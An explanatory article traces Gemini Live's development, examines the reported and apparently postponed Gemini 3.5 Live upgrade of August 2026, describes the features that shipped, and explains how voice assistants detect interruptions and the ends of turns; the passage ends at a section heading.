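# Gemini Live's reported August 2026 upgrade for interruptions, visuals and multiple languages

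## What is Gemini Live, and what could it do before August 2026?

Gemini Live is the mode for spoken conversation in Gemini, Google's AI assistant app. Users can also turn on their phone's camera or share its screen and talk about what appears there. Google launched the mode in August 2024 and changed the model behind it several times over the next two years. On 26 August 2026, the technology news site TechRadar reported another change, to a model called Gemini 3.5 Live that would handle interruptions, live visuals and mixed languages better. Gemini Live could already handle all three to some degree.

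To start a conversation on an Android phone, a user opens the Gemini app and taps the Live button, or says "Hey Google, let's talk", according to Google's help page *Talk naturally with Gemini Live*. The conversation can continue while the user is in another app or the phone is locked. After the session ends, a transcript remains in the app, and the user can continue by typing or go back to voice.

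Text chat is simpler for the software to manage because the user marks the end of each message by sending it. In a spoken conversation, the software has to work out from the sound alone when the user has finished, and a delay of a few seconds, which hardly matters in a text chat, becomes an awkward silence. In May 2025, Google said in *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful* that Live conversations were five times as long as text ones on average, though it did not specify whether it was counting minutes, turns or words.

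### Two ways to build a voice assistant

The older design chains three programs: one transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Most voice assistants in practical use work this way, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), partly because developers can replace any one part without changing the others.

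Chaining programs adds delay, since each needs something from the one before it. *X-Talk* (2025), which argues for chained systems, divides this delay into the time taken to complete the transcript, generate the language model's first sentence and synthesise that sentence. The system first waits for half a second of silence to confirm that the user has stopped, but the published delays exclude this wait. In one combination, where transcription began only after the user had finished, the delay grew from about 0.6 seconds to more than 3.6 as the spoken input grew from five seconds to a minute. Transcribing while the user was still talking removed most of that growth.

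The newer design is a native audio model, a single model that takes in sound and produces sound, with no separate transcription or synthesis. *Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on the same 148 synthetic conversations, using an Amazon system in which managers rehearse difficult conversations with a simulated employee. The median wait before the first sound of a reply was 1.4 seconds for a native audio model, Amazon's Nova Sonic 2, and 4.2 seconds for a chain built around the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The estimated cost of a ten-turn session was 5 cents for the native audio model and 39 cents for the chain.

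Four AI judges scored the transcripts, however, and found by majority that the chain stayed in character and followed its instructions substantially better. Amazon put the chain into service despite its longer delay, and more than 40,000 managers used it over six months. The chain's scores hardly changed when the researchers gave it a weaker language model, so they concluded that its advantage came from the design rather than the particular model. This inference is reasonable but not secure, because they tested only one native audio model and another might follow instructions better. It is easier to generalise that chains are slower than native audio models, though not necessarily by how much.

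Besides adding delay, a chain passes only text between its parts, so the emotion, melody and speed of the user's voice never reach the language model, as *TASTE2* (2026) points out. "Fine" produces the same transcript whether the user says it cheerfully or through gritted teeth. A native audio model receives the sound itself and can in principle respond to the difference. It can also vary its own intonation and pace to suit what it is saying, which *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026) cites as a reason to build on such models.

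A model that can hear tone of voice may not understand it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four models that take in speech and answer in text, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with chains that first transcribed the speech with Whisper. At recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, Gemini got 51.9% right and the strongest chain, which saw only the words, got 51.8%. Gemini did better at detecting sarcasm, with 68.1% against 60.0%. When a babble of other voices was as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by 10.2 percentage points, against 2.6 for the chain. Gemini 2.0 Flash is older than the models discussed below, and Billa did not test spoken replies, so these figures are only indirect evidence about Gemini Live.

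### Tokens, function calling and the Live API

A model divides text, sound and images into small units called tokens. For Gemini models, a token of text is about four characters, according to Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens*. Recorded audio uses 32 tokens a second and recorded video uses 263. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can consider at once, so it limits how much of a conversation the model can use.

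Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* lists an input limit of 131,072 tokens for the model that Google began using for Gemini Live in March 2026. If live audio uses tokens at the same rate as recorded audio, audio alone would reach that limit in about 68 minutes. A camera feed would reach it considerably sooner. After that, the conversation can continue only if the software drops or condenses earlier parts.

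To check a calendar, a model needs function calling, which lets it send requests to outside software. The developer gives the model a list of available actions. When the user needs one of them, the model produces a structured request, the outside software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result in its answer. When a user asks Gemini Live what meetings they have this week, the model uses function calling to get the information from Google Calendar. Calendar is one of three apps that Google opened to Live for workplace accounts in August 2025, according to Google's *Incorporate information from Calendar, Tasks, and Keep in your conversations* (2025). Gemini 3.1 Flash Live does not begin to respond until the result has arrived, so a slow search can leave the user waiting.

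Google also offers its live models to outside developers through an interface called the Live API. According to Google's *Gemini Live API overview*, the developer's program keeps a connection open, sends a stream of audio, text and still frames from a camera (one per second), and receives speech. Much of the technical detail Google publishes about its live models concerns this interface rather than the Gemini app, which may behave differently. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* lists a limit of 15 minutes for audio-only sessions and 2 minutes for sessions with video, unless the developer uses techniques to extend them. These limits don't necessarily apply to conversations in the app.

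### From the launch to native audio, 2024–2025

Google launched Gemini Live on 13 August 2024, in English, for paying Gemini Advanced subscribers with Android phones. *Gemini makes your mobile device a powerful AI assistant* (Hsiao, 2024) told users that they could interrupt a reply to go deeper into a particular point, so interruption has been a feature since launch. When Google extended Live to workplace accounts in May 2025, *Conduct in-depth two-way conversations with Gemini Live* (Google, 2025) again said that users could interrupt.

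*New in Gemini* (Walter, 2024) announced Gemini Live's expansion to more than 40 languages on Android on 3 October 2024. But users could have at most two languages per device and had to choose them beforehand in the settings.

In March 2025, Google began letting subscribers share their camera or screen during a conversation. *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing* (Sheth, 2025) reported that this was extended on 7 April to everyone with a Pixel 9 or Samsung Galaxy S25 phone. In May, Google made the feature free for all users on Android and iOS. At this stage the assistant could only talk about what the camera showed. In August 2025, Google's post *Gemini Live* announced on-screen guidance, which lets the assistant mark things in the picture. For example, a user can point the camera at a toolbox and ask for the right tool, and the app highlights it.

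The guidance feature took longer to roll out than Google had suggested. The August post promised it for the new Pixel 10 phones on 28 August and for other Android devices starting the same week, with iOS to follow. In September, Google's *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in September's Gemini Drop* still described it as coming soon to all Android and iOS devices. Later in the autumn, 9to5Google's *Gemini Live native audio more widely rolling out on Android* reported that the feature was widely available on Android, including on free accounts, but not on the iOS devices the site checked.

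The same August post promised more expressive speech, with better intonation, rhythm and pitch. Some users had it in October, and *5 ways to have more natural conversations with Gemini* (Sun, 2025) announced it for Android and iOS on 12 November 2025. Users could now ask the assistant to talk faster or slower, or to put on an accent. Google did not name the model, but Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025) said it was probably the native audio version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Google had described that model to developers in very similar terms.

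On 12 December 2025, Google began rolling out an updated Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio in Gemini Live. According to Xu and Sainath's *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, the update made function calling more reliable and helped the model retrieve what had come up earlier in a conversation. Android Authority's *Gemini is getting even better at handling natural conversations* (2025) reported two further changes, announced by Google vice president Josh Woodward. Gemini Live would no longer cut users off when they paused for too long mid-sentence, and users could mute the microphone while it was talking to avoid interrupting it by accident. Together, the changes suggest that the assistant had been interrupting users and was itself being interrupted by stray sounds.

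### Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and the 2026 redesign

On 26 March 2026 Google moved Gemini Live to a new native audio model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Wu and Ding, 2026) promised ordinary users that the model would respond faster than its predecessor and follow the thread of a conversation for twice as long. *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026) stressed to developers that the model was better at separating relevant speech from background noise such as traffic or a television. It also said the model was more reliable at calling outside tools during a live conversation.

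These are Google's own claims, and they are hard to check. Neither announcement gives a response time in seconds or a conversation length in minutes, so "faster" and "twice as long" have no stated baseline. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), reports benchmark results for following instructions, reasoning about audio and function calling, but none for delay. The best of those scores came with the model's "thinking" set to high, whereas Google set the default for developers to minimal to keep delay low.

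Wu and Ding described the new model, 3.1 Flash Live, as better at picking up pitch and pace, and at adjusting to a user's frustration or confusion. Yet according to Google's specification page for developers, it did not yet support "affective dialogue", an optional feature that adapts the reply to the emotion in the user's voice. The previous model had offered this feature through the Live API. The two statements are compatible if the new model was generally better at recognising tone of voice but lacked the dedicated feature.

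Fortin and Schaeff also reported that the new model supported more than 90 languages for live conversation. Google offered the app in fewer languages. In May 2026, Google reported in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) that the app had users in more than 70 languages. Both numbers are far above the two per device of October 2024, although a count of supported languages is weak evidence of how well a model handles a speaker who mixes them.

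Google next changed the app around the model. At its I/O developer conference in May 2026, it introduced the Neural Expressive redesign, which built Live into the main chat so that users could switch between typing and talking in one conversation. Live no longer filled the screen. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out 'Neural Expressive' redesign, 3.5 Flash, 24/7 Spark agent* (2026) described a waveform in a small panel, with buttons for video and screen sharing on one side and for muting and closing on the other.

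In June, Live also gained access to a user's past chats and to information from some connected apps, but only in English and in the United States. In *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info*, Li (2026) tried the feature and found that Live referred to earlier conversations, even though a settings page in the Android app still listed it as "coming soon".

The May announcements included Gemini 3.5 Flash, a new general-purpose model for the Gemini app. Users of the app therefore already knew the number 3.5 three months before TechRadar's report, but Google's post about the redesign did not name a 3.5 model for live dialogue.

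## What was reported on 26 August 2026, and what did Google release?

Google almost certainly did not release Gemini 3.5 Live on 26 August 2026, though several news sites reported that it had. According to The Verge's *Google’s new AI transcription edits out your ‘ums’ and ‘ahs’*, Google had told the site in advance that the model would launch that day. After the article appeared, Google told the site that the model was not launching yet. Google did release a transcription model, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, and features that let people use Gemini Live to sort their email or hand over longer tasks.

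### What the news sites reported

TechRadar reported that Gemini 3.5 Live was replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. The new model would handle interruptions, live visuals and mixed languages better, and would be able to use tools in the background during a conversation.

A Chinese-language summary written for the news service SunMedia, *Google Gemini Live 大幅升級* (何, 2026), appeared in Taiwan the next morning. It credited TechRadar with the claim that a conversation would stay coherent after an interruption, as it would with a person. It also said that two models for developers, Gemini 3.5 Live Experimental and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, were available through Google's developer services.

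何's one example of the visual abilities probably belongs to a different model. 何 wrote that people using Gemini on a Mac could combine a spoken command with what was on the screen to summarise a local file, rework text for another app or generate an image at the cursor. *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, Google's announcement of its transcription model, attributes the same three uses, in the same order, to Transcribe. Google had already introduced this way of working on the Mac on 29 July, according to its *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app. It is unclear whether TechRadar or SunMedia mixed up the two models, but the example is not evidence of what Gemini 3.5 Live could do with a camera or a shared screen.

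TechRadar's other claims closely match the advance material Google gave The Verge. In it, Google described Gemini 3.5 Live as better at handling mid-sentence interruptions, recognising languages and processing live visuals. Google said Gemini 3.5 Live Experimental would also narrate its progress step by step while reasoning about a more complex task. TechRadar probably worked from the same material. If so, its report is a fair record of what Google intended to announce, but it contains no independent evidence of how well the model worked.

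The number of sites that carried the news adds little to its reliability. SunMedia relied on TechRadar. The technology site tbreak reported that Transcribe was launching alongside 3.5 Live and 3.5 Live Experimental, and cited The Verge for other details in the same passage. The Verge's first version also presented all three as new models. These reports probably all go back to one briefing from Google, so they all became wrong when Google changed its plans.

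### How the sites corrected their reports

The Verge explained in an update dated 26 August that Google had mentioned both live models before publication but now said it was announcing only Transcribe. Google gave no new launch date.

Android Authority, which covers Android phones and software, made a similar change. Its article *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026) appeared at 16:00 UTC (noon in New York), and the site last changed the page at 23:57 UTC. According to a note at the end, the site removed a reference to unnamed "future Gemini models not yet launching". These are very probably 3.5 Live and 3.5 Live Experimental, because The Verge named those two when it corrected an article on the same announcement.

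Parts of the original article seem to have survived the edit. The headline still advertises better real-time dialogue, an odd description of a model that turns speech into text. The summary at the top refers to new "models", plural, and describes Transcribe as the start of their debut.

The article's list of products also differs from Google's. Android Authority reported that Transcribe was rolling out to everyone in Search Live, Gemini Live, Docs, Keep, Gmail, the Gemini app and Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. For ordinary users, Google listed only the Gemini app on Macs, in English, and a dictation feature called Rambler on Android, in some countries and languages, with the Chrome browser to follow. The longer list may have originally described the dialogue models, and Android Authority may have left it in place when it removed their names. *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini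 Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026), published three weeks later, fits this explanation because its headline lists three of the same products as using a new dialogue model. But Gemini Live also keeps a written transcript of each conversation, so Google may have planned to use Transcribe there as well.

TechRadar's own page may have changed too. A stored copy of the page at the report's web address, without the "www", contains an unrelated TechRadar article from mid-August, *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026), about the logos on AI-generated images. TechRadar may have withdrawn its report and redirected readers, or the page may have been stored incorrectly.

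At 00:42 UTC on 27 August, 45 minutes after Android Authority last edited its page, SunMedia published a summary that still repeated the original claim that Gemini 3.5 Live was the assistant's new engine.

### What Google's own records contain

Google published two relevant posts on 26 August. One announced Transcribe, which turns speech into formatted text, drops filler words and handles speakers who correct themselves mid-sentence. The other announced the new features in Gemini Live. Neither mentions a new dialogue model.

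Google's documentation for developers also shows no release of 3.5 Live. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), an independent log of changes to that documentation, has an entry for 18:03 UTC, two hours after Android Authority's article appeared. By then Google had added guides, prices and a model page for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and its streaming version, Transcribe Live, but nothing for 3.5 Live. Google's (2026) release notes for the Gemini API, which developers use to access its models, list only the two transcription models under 26 August. The next live dialogue models listed are Gemini 3.8 Live and its Extended Thinking variant, on 15 September. The notes run to 13 October and have no entry for 3.5 Live.

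This absence matters because Google has usually released such models to developers and to the app together, as it did in December 2025, in March 2026, and on 15 September with Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. If it had moved Gemini Live to a new model on 26 August, an entry for developers would normally have appeared the same day.

However, the release notes also omit Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, a speech translator that Google released before Transcribe, so a model can exist without an entry. On 26 August, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published a model card, a short document describing a model's design, limits and safety tests. The card, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), covers Live Translate and both transcription models, but its title does not include 3.5 Live.

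Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026), published on 1 September, describes Transcribe and the new Gemini Live features, along with the month's phones, video tools and weather models, but does not mention 3.5 Live. It would be surprising for Google to leave out a new model for the voice mode of an app with more than a billion monthly users.

A search for "Gemini 3.5 Live" can turn up real products that are unrelated to the reported upgrade. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes a model that accepts only speech, returns a translation and cannot call outside tools, so it could not be the model TechRadar described. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live produces text and does not hold a conversation.

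### Why the model did not appear

The simplest explanation is that Google planned to launch Gemini 3.5 Live on 26 August and postponed it too late to stop the articles. The Verge's update directly supports this because it records what Google said before and after publication. A late postponement also explains the similar descriptions in TechRadar and The Verge, and the correction at Android Authority. Google has given no reason for the delay. A technical fault, a safety concern or a decision to wait for a better model would all fit the known facts.

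Google may later have released the same model under another number. Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking arrived 20 days after the reports. Like the pair Google had described to The Verge, they consist of a general dialogue model and a variant for harder problems. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* advertises models that work on complex questions in the background while speaking, understand visual input and judge when to talk or stay silent. These abilities overlap considerably with what Google promised in August.

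The numbering also makes a change of name plausible. Google's release notes list Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September, so a dialogue model numbered 3.5 would have looked old at launch. But Google released Transcribe under the number 3.5 on the day in question, so an old number alone did not prevent a launch.

Similar descriptions are also weak evidence that two models are the same, because a company is likely to claim better handling of interruptions and images for any two successive voice models. Google may have relabelled the August model, trained it further or replaced it with one based on the newer 3.8 Flash. Without a statement from Google, the link between 3.5 Live and 3.8 Live remains a reasonable guess.

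A quiet or partial rollout is less likely, because Google told The Verge that Gemini 3.5 Live was not launching, and there is no known report from a user who had it. Google often gives new features to some users before others, as it did with Gemini Live's more expressive voices in 2025, so it could have tested the model on a few accounts. But even that would not amount to the general replacement that TechRadar reported. Gemini Live therefore probably continued to use Gemini 3.1 Flash Live until mid-September, although Google did not say so explicitly.

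### The features that did roll out

On 26 August, Google added features to Gemini Live that changed what users could do with the assistant, whichever model was running it. Joshi (2026), in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, announced four: tasks through an agent called Spark, a spoken Daily Brief, control of Gmail by voice, and Personal Intelligence. Joshi, who directs the product, said one reason for them was that 63% of users talk to Gemini out loud. Google did not explain how it counted these users. The figure could include people who dictate a single question, so it may not be the share who use Gemini Live.

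Several of the features were already available elsewhere in the Gemini app. The Next Web's *Gemini Live gains agentic tasks, voice inbox control and personal intelligence* (2026) noted that Google had introduced Spark and Daily Brief in May, and that the new part was voice access to them in one conversation.

Spark is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. It works in Google Docs, Sheets and Drive and on the web, and can continue for days or weeks while the app is closed. In May, Google offered it to selected testers and promised it to US subscribers on its most expensive plan. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) reported that more users around the world had gained access. By then, Spark could also use people's saved passwords, with their permission, for errands such as arranging to view an apartment.

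Users can now give Spark spoken instructions through Gemini Live, even disorganized ones. Joshi suggests talking through a half-formed idea while out and having Spark organize the main themes into an outline in Google Docs.

Daily Brief summarizes the day's priorities. In the May version, users read it in the app. In Gemini Live, they can ask for it and hear the important items from Gmail and Calendar without looking at a screen.

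The Gmail feature lets users search, summarise, star, archive and delete messages by voice. A parent could ask whether the children's school had sent anything urgent that day. Google had already mentioned catching up on emails when it redesigned Gemini Live in May, so the larger change is probably that users can now act on messages as well as hear about them. Joshi does not list writing or sending replies, or say whether the assistant asks for confirmation before deleting a message. Confirmation matters more in speech than on a screen, because the assistant could mishear a name and delete the wrong email.

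Personal Intelligence gives the assistant access to earlier conversations and to information in Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. A user can ask for the name of a restaurant from last summer's trip to New York, or for a recipe from yesterday's chat. Gemini Live had offered a more limited version since June. Users have to connect their apps before the assistant can use them.

Google wants people to use the four features without having to choose between them. In Joshi's example, the user doesn't have to name Spark or Daily Brief. While making coffee, they ask what the day looks like, and Gemini summarizes the morning's schedule and mentions some school newsletters and sports timetables in the inbox. They then ask Gemini to add the event invitations in those emails to the family calendar, with driving times, and Gemini passes that job to Spark.

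### From a spoken request to a finished document

*Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a request that results in a document. The user asks for a plan of vegetarian, high-protein dinners for next week that includes a recipe they recently saved, and for a grocery list with all the ingredients.

The user taps the Live icon and says all this in ordinary speech. The live model has to interpret the request and identify it as a job for Spark because it needs several steps. It then passes the request to Spark. Google has not described this handover in detail, but function calling would be the obvious method.

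In Joshi's version of the example, the user keeps recipes in Google Docs, so Spark would have to search there for the one the user meant. It can then choose dinners for the other days, check them against the two dietary conditions, add up the ingredients, and put a meal plan and grocery list in a Google Doc. The user can do something else while Spark works, and can also ask Gemini to keep the plan going every week.

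An early mistake would affect the rest of the job. If the live model missed the word "vegetarian", Spark could produce a complete plan with chicken dishes, and the user wouldn't know until they opened the document. Neither Joshi nor Oberoi reports how often such requests succeed or how long they take. The animation in Oberoi's article comes from Google, so the example shows the intended result, not a test of the feature.

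### Subscriptions and countries

Two of the features were free and two required a subscription. Google's post gave the subscription levels but no countries. Thurrott (2026), writing the day after the announcement, reported both:

| Feature in Gemini Live | Lowest subscription | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail by voice | None | Worldwide |
| Personal Intelligence | None | Worldwide |
| Daily Brief | Google AI Plus | United States |
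| Tasks through Spark | Google AI Pro | United States |

The limit on Daily Brief fits Google's earlier practice, since in May the company offered the written version only to subscribers in the United States. The limit on Spark is less certain. Google had already extended Spark to other countries in July, so a restriction to the United States would have to apply only to giving it tasks through Gemini Live. That is possible, because Google often releases a feature in one part of an app before another, but Thurrott is the only source for the restriction.

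According to Oberoi, subscribers also have to turn on memory and connect their apps in the Personal Intelligence section of the Gemini app. Even then, Thurrott reported, Spark always needs a person's approval for online payments and other sensitive actions.

The Next Web noted that Google's post did not mention languages or any exception for Europe, where the company had held back its assistant once before. The Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on the largest online platforms, requires a company to get a user's consent before combining personal data from certain services with data from its other services. Those certain services include Search and YouTube but not Gmail or Photos. Personal Intelligence uses data from all four. Google asks users to connect their apps first, but The Next Web did not establish whether that step satisfies the law.

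Google has agreed with the European Commission that by July 2027 it must let rival assistants on Android offer comparable functions, including voice commands that wake the assistant and actions inside apps. The Next Web argued that each new ability in Gemini Live therefore adds to what Google will have to make possible for rivals.

### Did Gemini Live lack tools?

TechRadar also stated that Gemini Live lacked tools at the time of its report. Taken literally, this was about a year out of date. *Gemini Live rolls out Google Calendar, Tasks, and Keep apps access* (Li, 2025) reported in the summer of 2025 that the assistant could use these three apps and Google Maps on both Android and iOS. Some users had access in late June, and Google extended it widely over the following weeks. On Samsung phones, the assistant could also use Samsung's own calendar, notes and reminders.

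Users could look up information through these connections and also create calendar events, set reminders or start lists. The app showed an "Undo" button after some of these actions. Users did not have to name the app and could ask a general question about the day's reminders. The connections also worked with the camera and screen sharing, so a user could point the phone at a poster and ask Gemini Live to add the date to the calendar. In May 2026 Google again described Gemini Live as connecting directly to users' apps, for tasks such as comparing products.

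TechRadar may have meant only that Gemini Live could not use tools in the background. Some evidence supports this reading. In the version for developers, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has to wait for each tool's result before it answers (synchronous function calling). With asynchronous function calling, the model can continue the conversation while the tool runs and use the result when it arrives. Google lists this as the default for Gemini 3.8 Live. If Google had planned the same for 3.5 Live, TechRadar could easily have shortened "cannot use tools in the background" to "has no tools".

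Spark can partly avoid the wait, even with the older model. If Spark accepts the meal-planning job and confirms this at once, the live model has the reply it was waiting for and can keep talking while Spark works. This would not help with a quick question, such as the name of that restaurant in New York, because the user needs the answer before the conversation can move on.

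## How does a voice assistant cope with being interrupted?

Barge-in means that a user speaks while the assistant is still talking. The assistant should then stop and listen, which depends on a chain of steps on the phone and on Google's servers. If one of them fails, the assistant may keep talking, fall silent or answer the wrong request. Google had planned to announce better handling of interruptions in August, and the improvement could have involved any of these steps.

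### What happens during a barge-in

The microphone has to stay open while the assistant talks. Gemini Live lets users mute it during replies, but this prevents deliberate interruptions as well as accidental ones.

An open microphone also picks up the assistant's own voice from the loudspeaker, which an echo canceller removes. The phone has an exact copy of the sound it is playing, so the software can estimate how that sound changes on its way through the room and subtract the estimate from the microphone signal, ideally leaving only the user's voice. The estimate gets worse when the loudspeaker distorts at high volume, when the phone moves, or when both voices overlap, as they do when the user interrupts. The assistant can interrupt itself if too much of its own voice remains, but subtracting too much also removes part of the user's voice, and the interruption may go unnoticed. Headphones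 avoid most of the problem.

The next step is voice activity detection, or deciding from the incoming sound whether someone is speaking. Google's servers do this by default in the Live API. A sensitive detector can stop the assistant when somebody coughs. A stricter one needs to hear more speech first, so it reacts later and can miss a quick "stop".

Once the detector has found speech, both the server and the app have to stop the reply. Google's server cancels the reply it is generating and sends the app a message with an "interrupted" flag, according to Google's *Live API* reference. The server generates speech faster than the app plays it, so the app usually holds a queue of unplayed audio. When the message arrives, the app should stop playback and empty the queue. Otherwise, the assistant will keep talking until the queue runs out, even though the model has stopped generating speech.

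The record of the conversation also needs correcting, because the model will use it to interpret what the user says next. Google keeps only the part of the reply that the server had already sent to the app, which can be much more than the user heard. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a test program that interrupted some systems once it had received three seconds of a reply. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two other systems, those three seconds arrived so fast that only 0.4 to 0.8 seconds would have played by then, so more than two seconds of unheard speech would have stayed in the record.

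If the user interrupts before hearing "and your four o'clock is cancelled", the model may treat the cancellation as already mentioned and never bring it up again. Google's reference includes an option for apps to report how far playback has got, but explains only how this affects the signal that ends a turn. It is unclear whether these reports also correct the model's record of what the user heard.

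Interrupting a reply also cancels any pending function calls, and the server sends the app their IDs. But the app may already have carried out the request, and cancelling a call does not restore a deleted email. Google says only that apps may try to undo such effects. This is a problem because people often interrupt when they notice the assistant is about to do the wrong thing. Google Cloud's *Configure language and voice* gives the same rules for speech and function calls next to sample code for Gemini 3.8 Live, so the newer model probably handles interruptions the same way.

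### An example in milliseconds

Suppose a user asks for the day's schedule and, two seconds into the answer, says "Just the afternoon, please". The figures below are illustrative, except for the 800 milliseconds of silence that ends a user's turn, which is roughly Google's default. Sound and messages take 50 milliseconds to travel each way.

| Time (ms) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2,000 | The phone starts playing the schedule |
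| 0 | The user starts to interrupt |
| 50 | The first sound of the interruption reaches the server |
| 250 | After 200 ms of speech, the detector reports an interruption. The server has sent 5,000 ms of the answer and cancels the rest |
| 300 | The phone receives the message, stops playing and empties its queue |
| 1,500 | The user finishes speaking |
| 1,550 | The last of the user's speech reaches the server |
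| 2,350 | After 800 ms of silence, the server ends the user's turn |
| 2,750 | The model produces the first sound of the new answer |
| 2,800 | The phone starts playing it |

The two voices overlap for only 300 milliseconds, which most people would hardly notice. The user then waits 1,300 milliseconds for the new answer, mostly because the server ends the turn only after a period of silence. The phone has played 2,300 of the 5,000 milliseconds it received, so the record still includes 2,700 milliseconds of the schedule that the user never heard.

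If the app failed to empty its queue, the old answer would keep playing until the 3,000-millisecond mark, overlapping the user's entire request and the start of the new answer.

### Sounds that resemble an interruption

In the example, the user wanted the assistant to stop. But listeners also say "mm-hm" or "right" to show that they are following. Linguists call these sounds backchannels, and the assistant should carry on through them. It should usually carry on, too, when the user says something to another person in the room. When the user pauses to think partway through speaking, the assistant should stay silent, even though nobody is talking.

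A detector that only distinguishes speech from silence cannot tell a real interruption from a backchannel (such as "mm-hm") or a remark to someone else, because all three are speech. It also cannot tell whether a silence is a pause for thought or the end of a turn.

Recognising the user's words helps an assistant decide whether to stop talking, but it is often not enough. "Right" is an answer if the assistant has just asked whether to send a message, but halfway through a list it is a backchannel, a sign that the user is listening. *Same Words, Different Actions* (2026) therefore tests systems on identical words in rewritten dialogues, where the context determines whether the assistant should stop.

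A voice agent can misread a backchannel as agreement. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared three voice agents that negotiate freight prices with truckers. The researchers played a recorded "ok" while each agent was talking. Two agents built as chains of separate programs went on to register a deal, one in 3 of 15 calls and the other in 2 of 15. OpenAI's GPT-Live, a native audio model, never did. The counts are too small to rank the agents, but even one accidental contract is a serious error.

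*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-minute call in which most of these cases occur. A simulated customer phones a shop to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address, and a Gemini 2.5 live model answers. Eight seconds in, the assistant says "Hello!" while the customer is in the middle of the word "problems". A minute later the customer interrupts with "Jigsaw first", and the assistant stops but then says nothing for five seconds. When the customer tells someone else "Give me a moment", the assistant breaks off and replies. When the customer tells the assistant "Yeah, that's it", it keeps talking. It responds correctly only to the "mm-hmm" near the end.

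### Why faster replies cause more false cut-offs

The simplest way to detect the end of a turn is to wait for a fixed length of silence. Suppose a user pauses ten times mid-sentence, for 150, 200, 250, 300, 400, 450, 600, 700, 900 and 1,500 milliseconds. The detector mistakes every pause longer than its threshold for the end of the turn. It also delays every reply by the whole threshold, even after a fluent sentence.

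| Silence threshold (ms) | False cut-offs in ten pauses (illustrative) | Wait added to every reply (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 200 |
| 500 | 4 | 500 |
| 800 | 2 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

No threshold gives good results in both columns. People do much better. Popoca Moran and colleagues cite research on ten languages in which the most common gap between speakers was at most 200 milliseconds. That is too short to wait for silence and then think of a reply, so people must plan their answers while the other person is still talking.

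In its guide, Google recommends that developers set a silence duration of 500 to 800 milliseconds. At 100 to 200 milliseconds, the server splits a sentence into fragments, which the model understands less well because it receives them separately. Yet the guide's sample code sets the duration to 100 milliseconds, so developers who copy it will get this problem. A reply in *Live API / Realtime / Audio*, a thread on Google's developer forum, gives 2,000 milliseconds as the maximum.

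Developers can also set how readily the server detects the start and end of speech. Each setting can be high or low, and both are high by default, so the server reacts quickly rather than waiting. Google describes another setting, prefix padding, in two ways. In the guide, it is the amount of earlier sound the server includes so that the first syllable isn't lost, but in the API reference, it is the amount of speech the detector needs before it reports a start. Only the second kind of padding would stop a short cough from interrupting the assistant.

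Developers can let their own app detect the end of speech, which avoids the server's wait, or take over detection completely. They can also turn off barge-in so the assistant always finishes its reply. Google does not say in its documentation which values it uses in the Gemini app.

A detector that considers the meaning of the words as well as silence can partly avoid the trade-off. A silence threshold alone treats "I'd like to fly to" and "I'd like to fly to Boston" the same way, although only the second is a complete request. With a detector that also uses meaning, the assistant can answer quickly after the complete request and wait longer after the incomplete one. Pitch also helps, since it often falls at the end of a statement.

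The Chinese retailer JD.com describes a detector of this kind in *JoyAI-Talker* (2026). It transcribes the user's speech in short pieces and labels each one. While the user is saying "What is your name?", the label stays at "partial" until the word "name" completes the question, so a silence after "your" would not trigger a reply. Short feedback such as "uh-huh" gets its own label. When a sentence is complete, the detector accepts speech meant for the assistant and rejects background voices, and the assistant answers only accepted sentences.

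Other systems combine the two methods. In the freight study, an agent built with the open-source software Pipecat waited for only 0.2 seconds of silence, and then a second program judged whether the turn was over. This helps with pauses but not with backchannels. On its default settings, the same agent stopped talking at almost every "ok" or "uh-huh".

Even good detectors make many mistakes. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems on recorded conversations. The strongest, which predicts upcoming speech from the sound so far, detected 84.5% of turn endings with a median delay of 368 milliseconds. It detected 94.5% of interruptions, but typically took almost a second. If an assistant waited that long before stopping, the user would have spoken several words over it.

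Google appears to rely on more than silence to decide when the model should answer. The Live API can report that the model is waiting for the user to continue. An optional feature called proactive audio lets the model stay silent when speech is irrelevant or does not yet contain a request. Google has not published how either decision works.

### Turn-based and full-duplex designs

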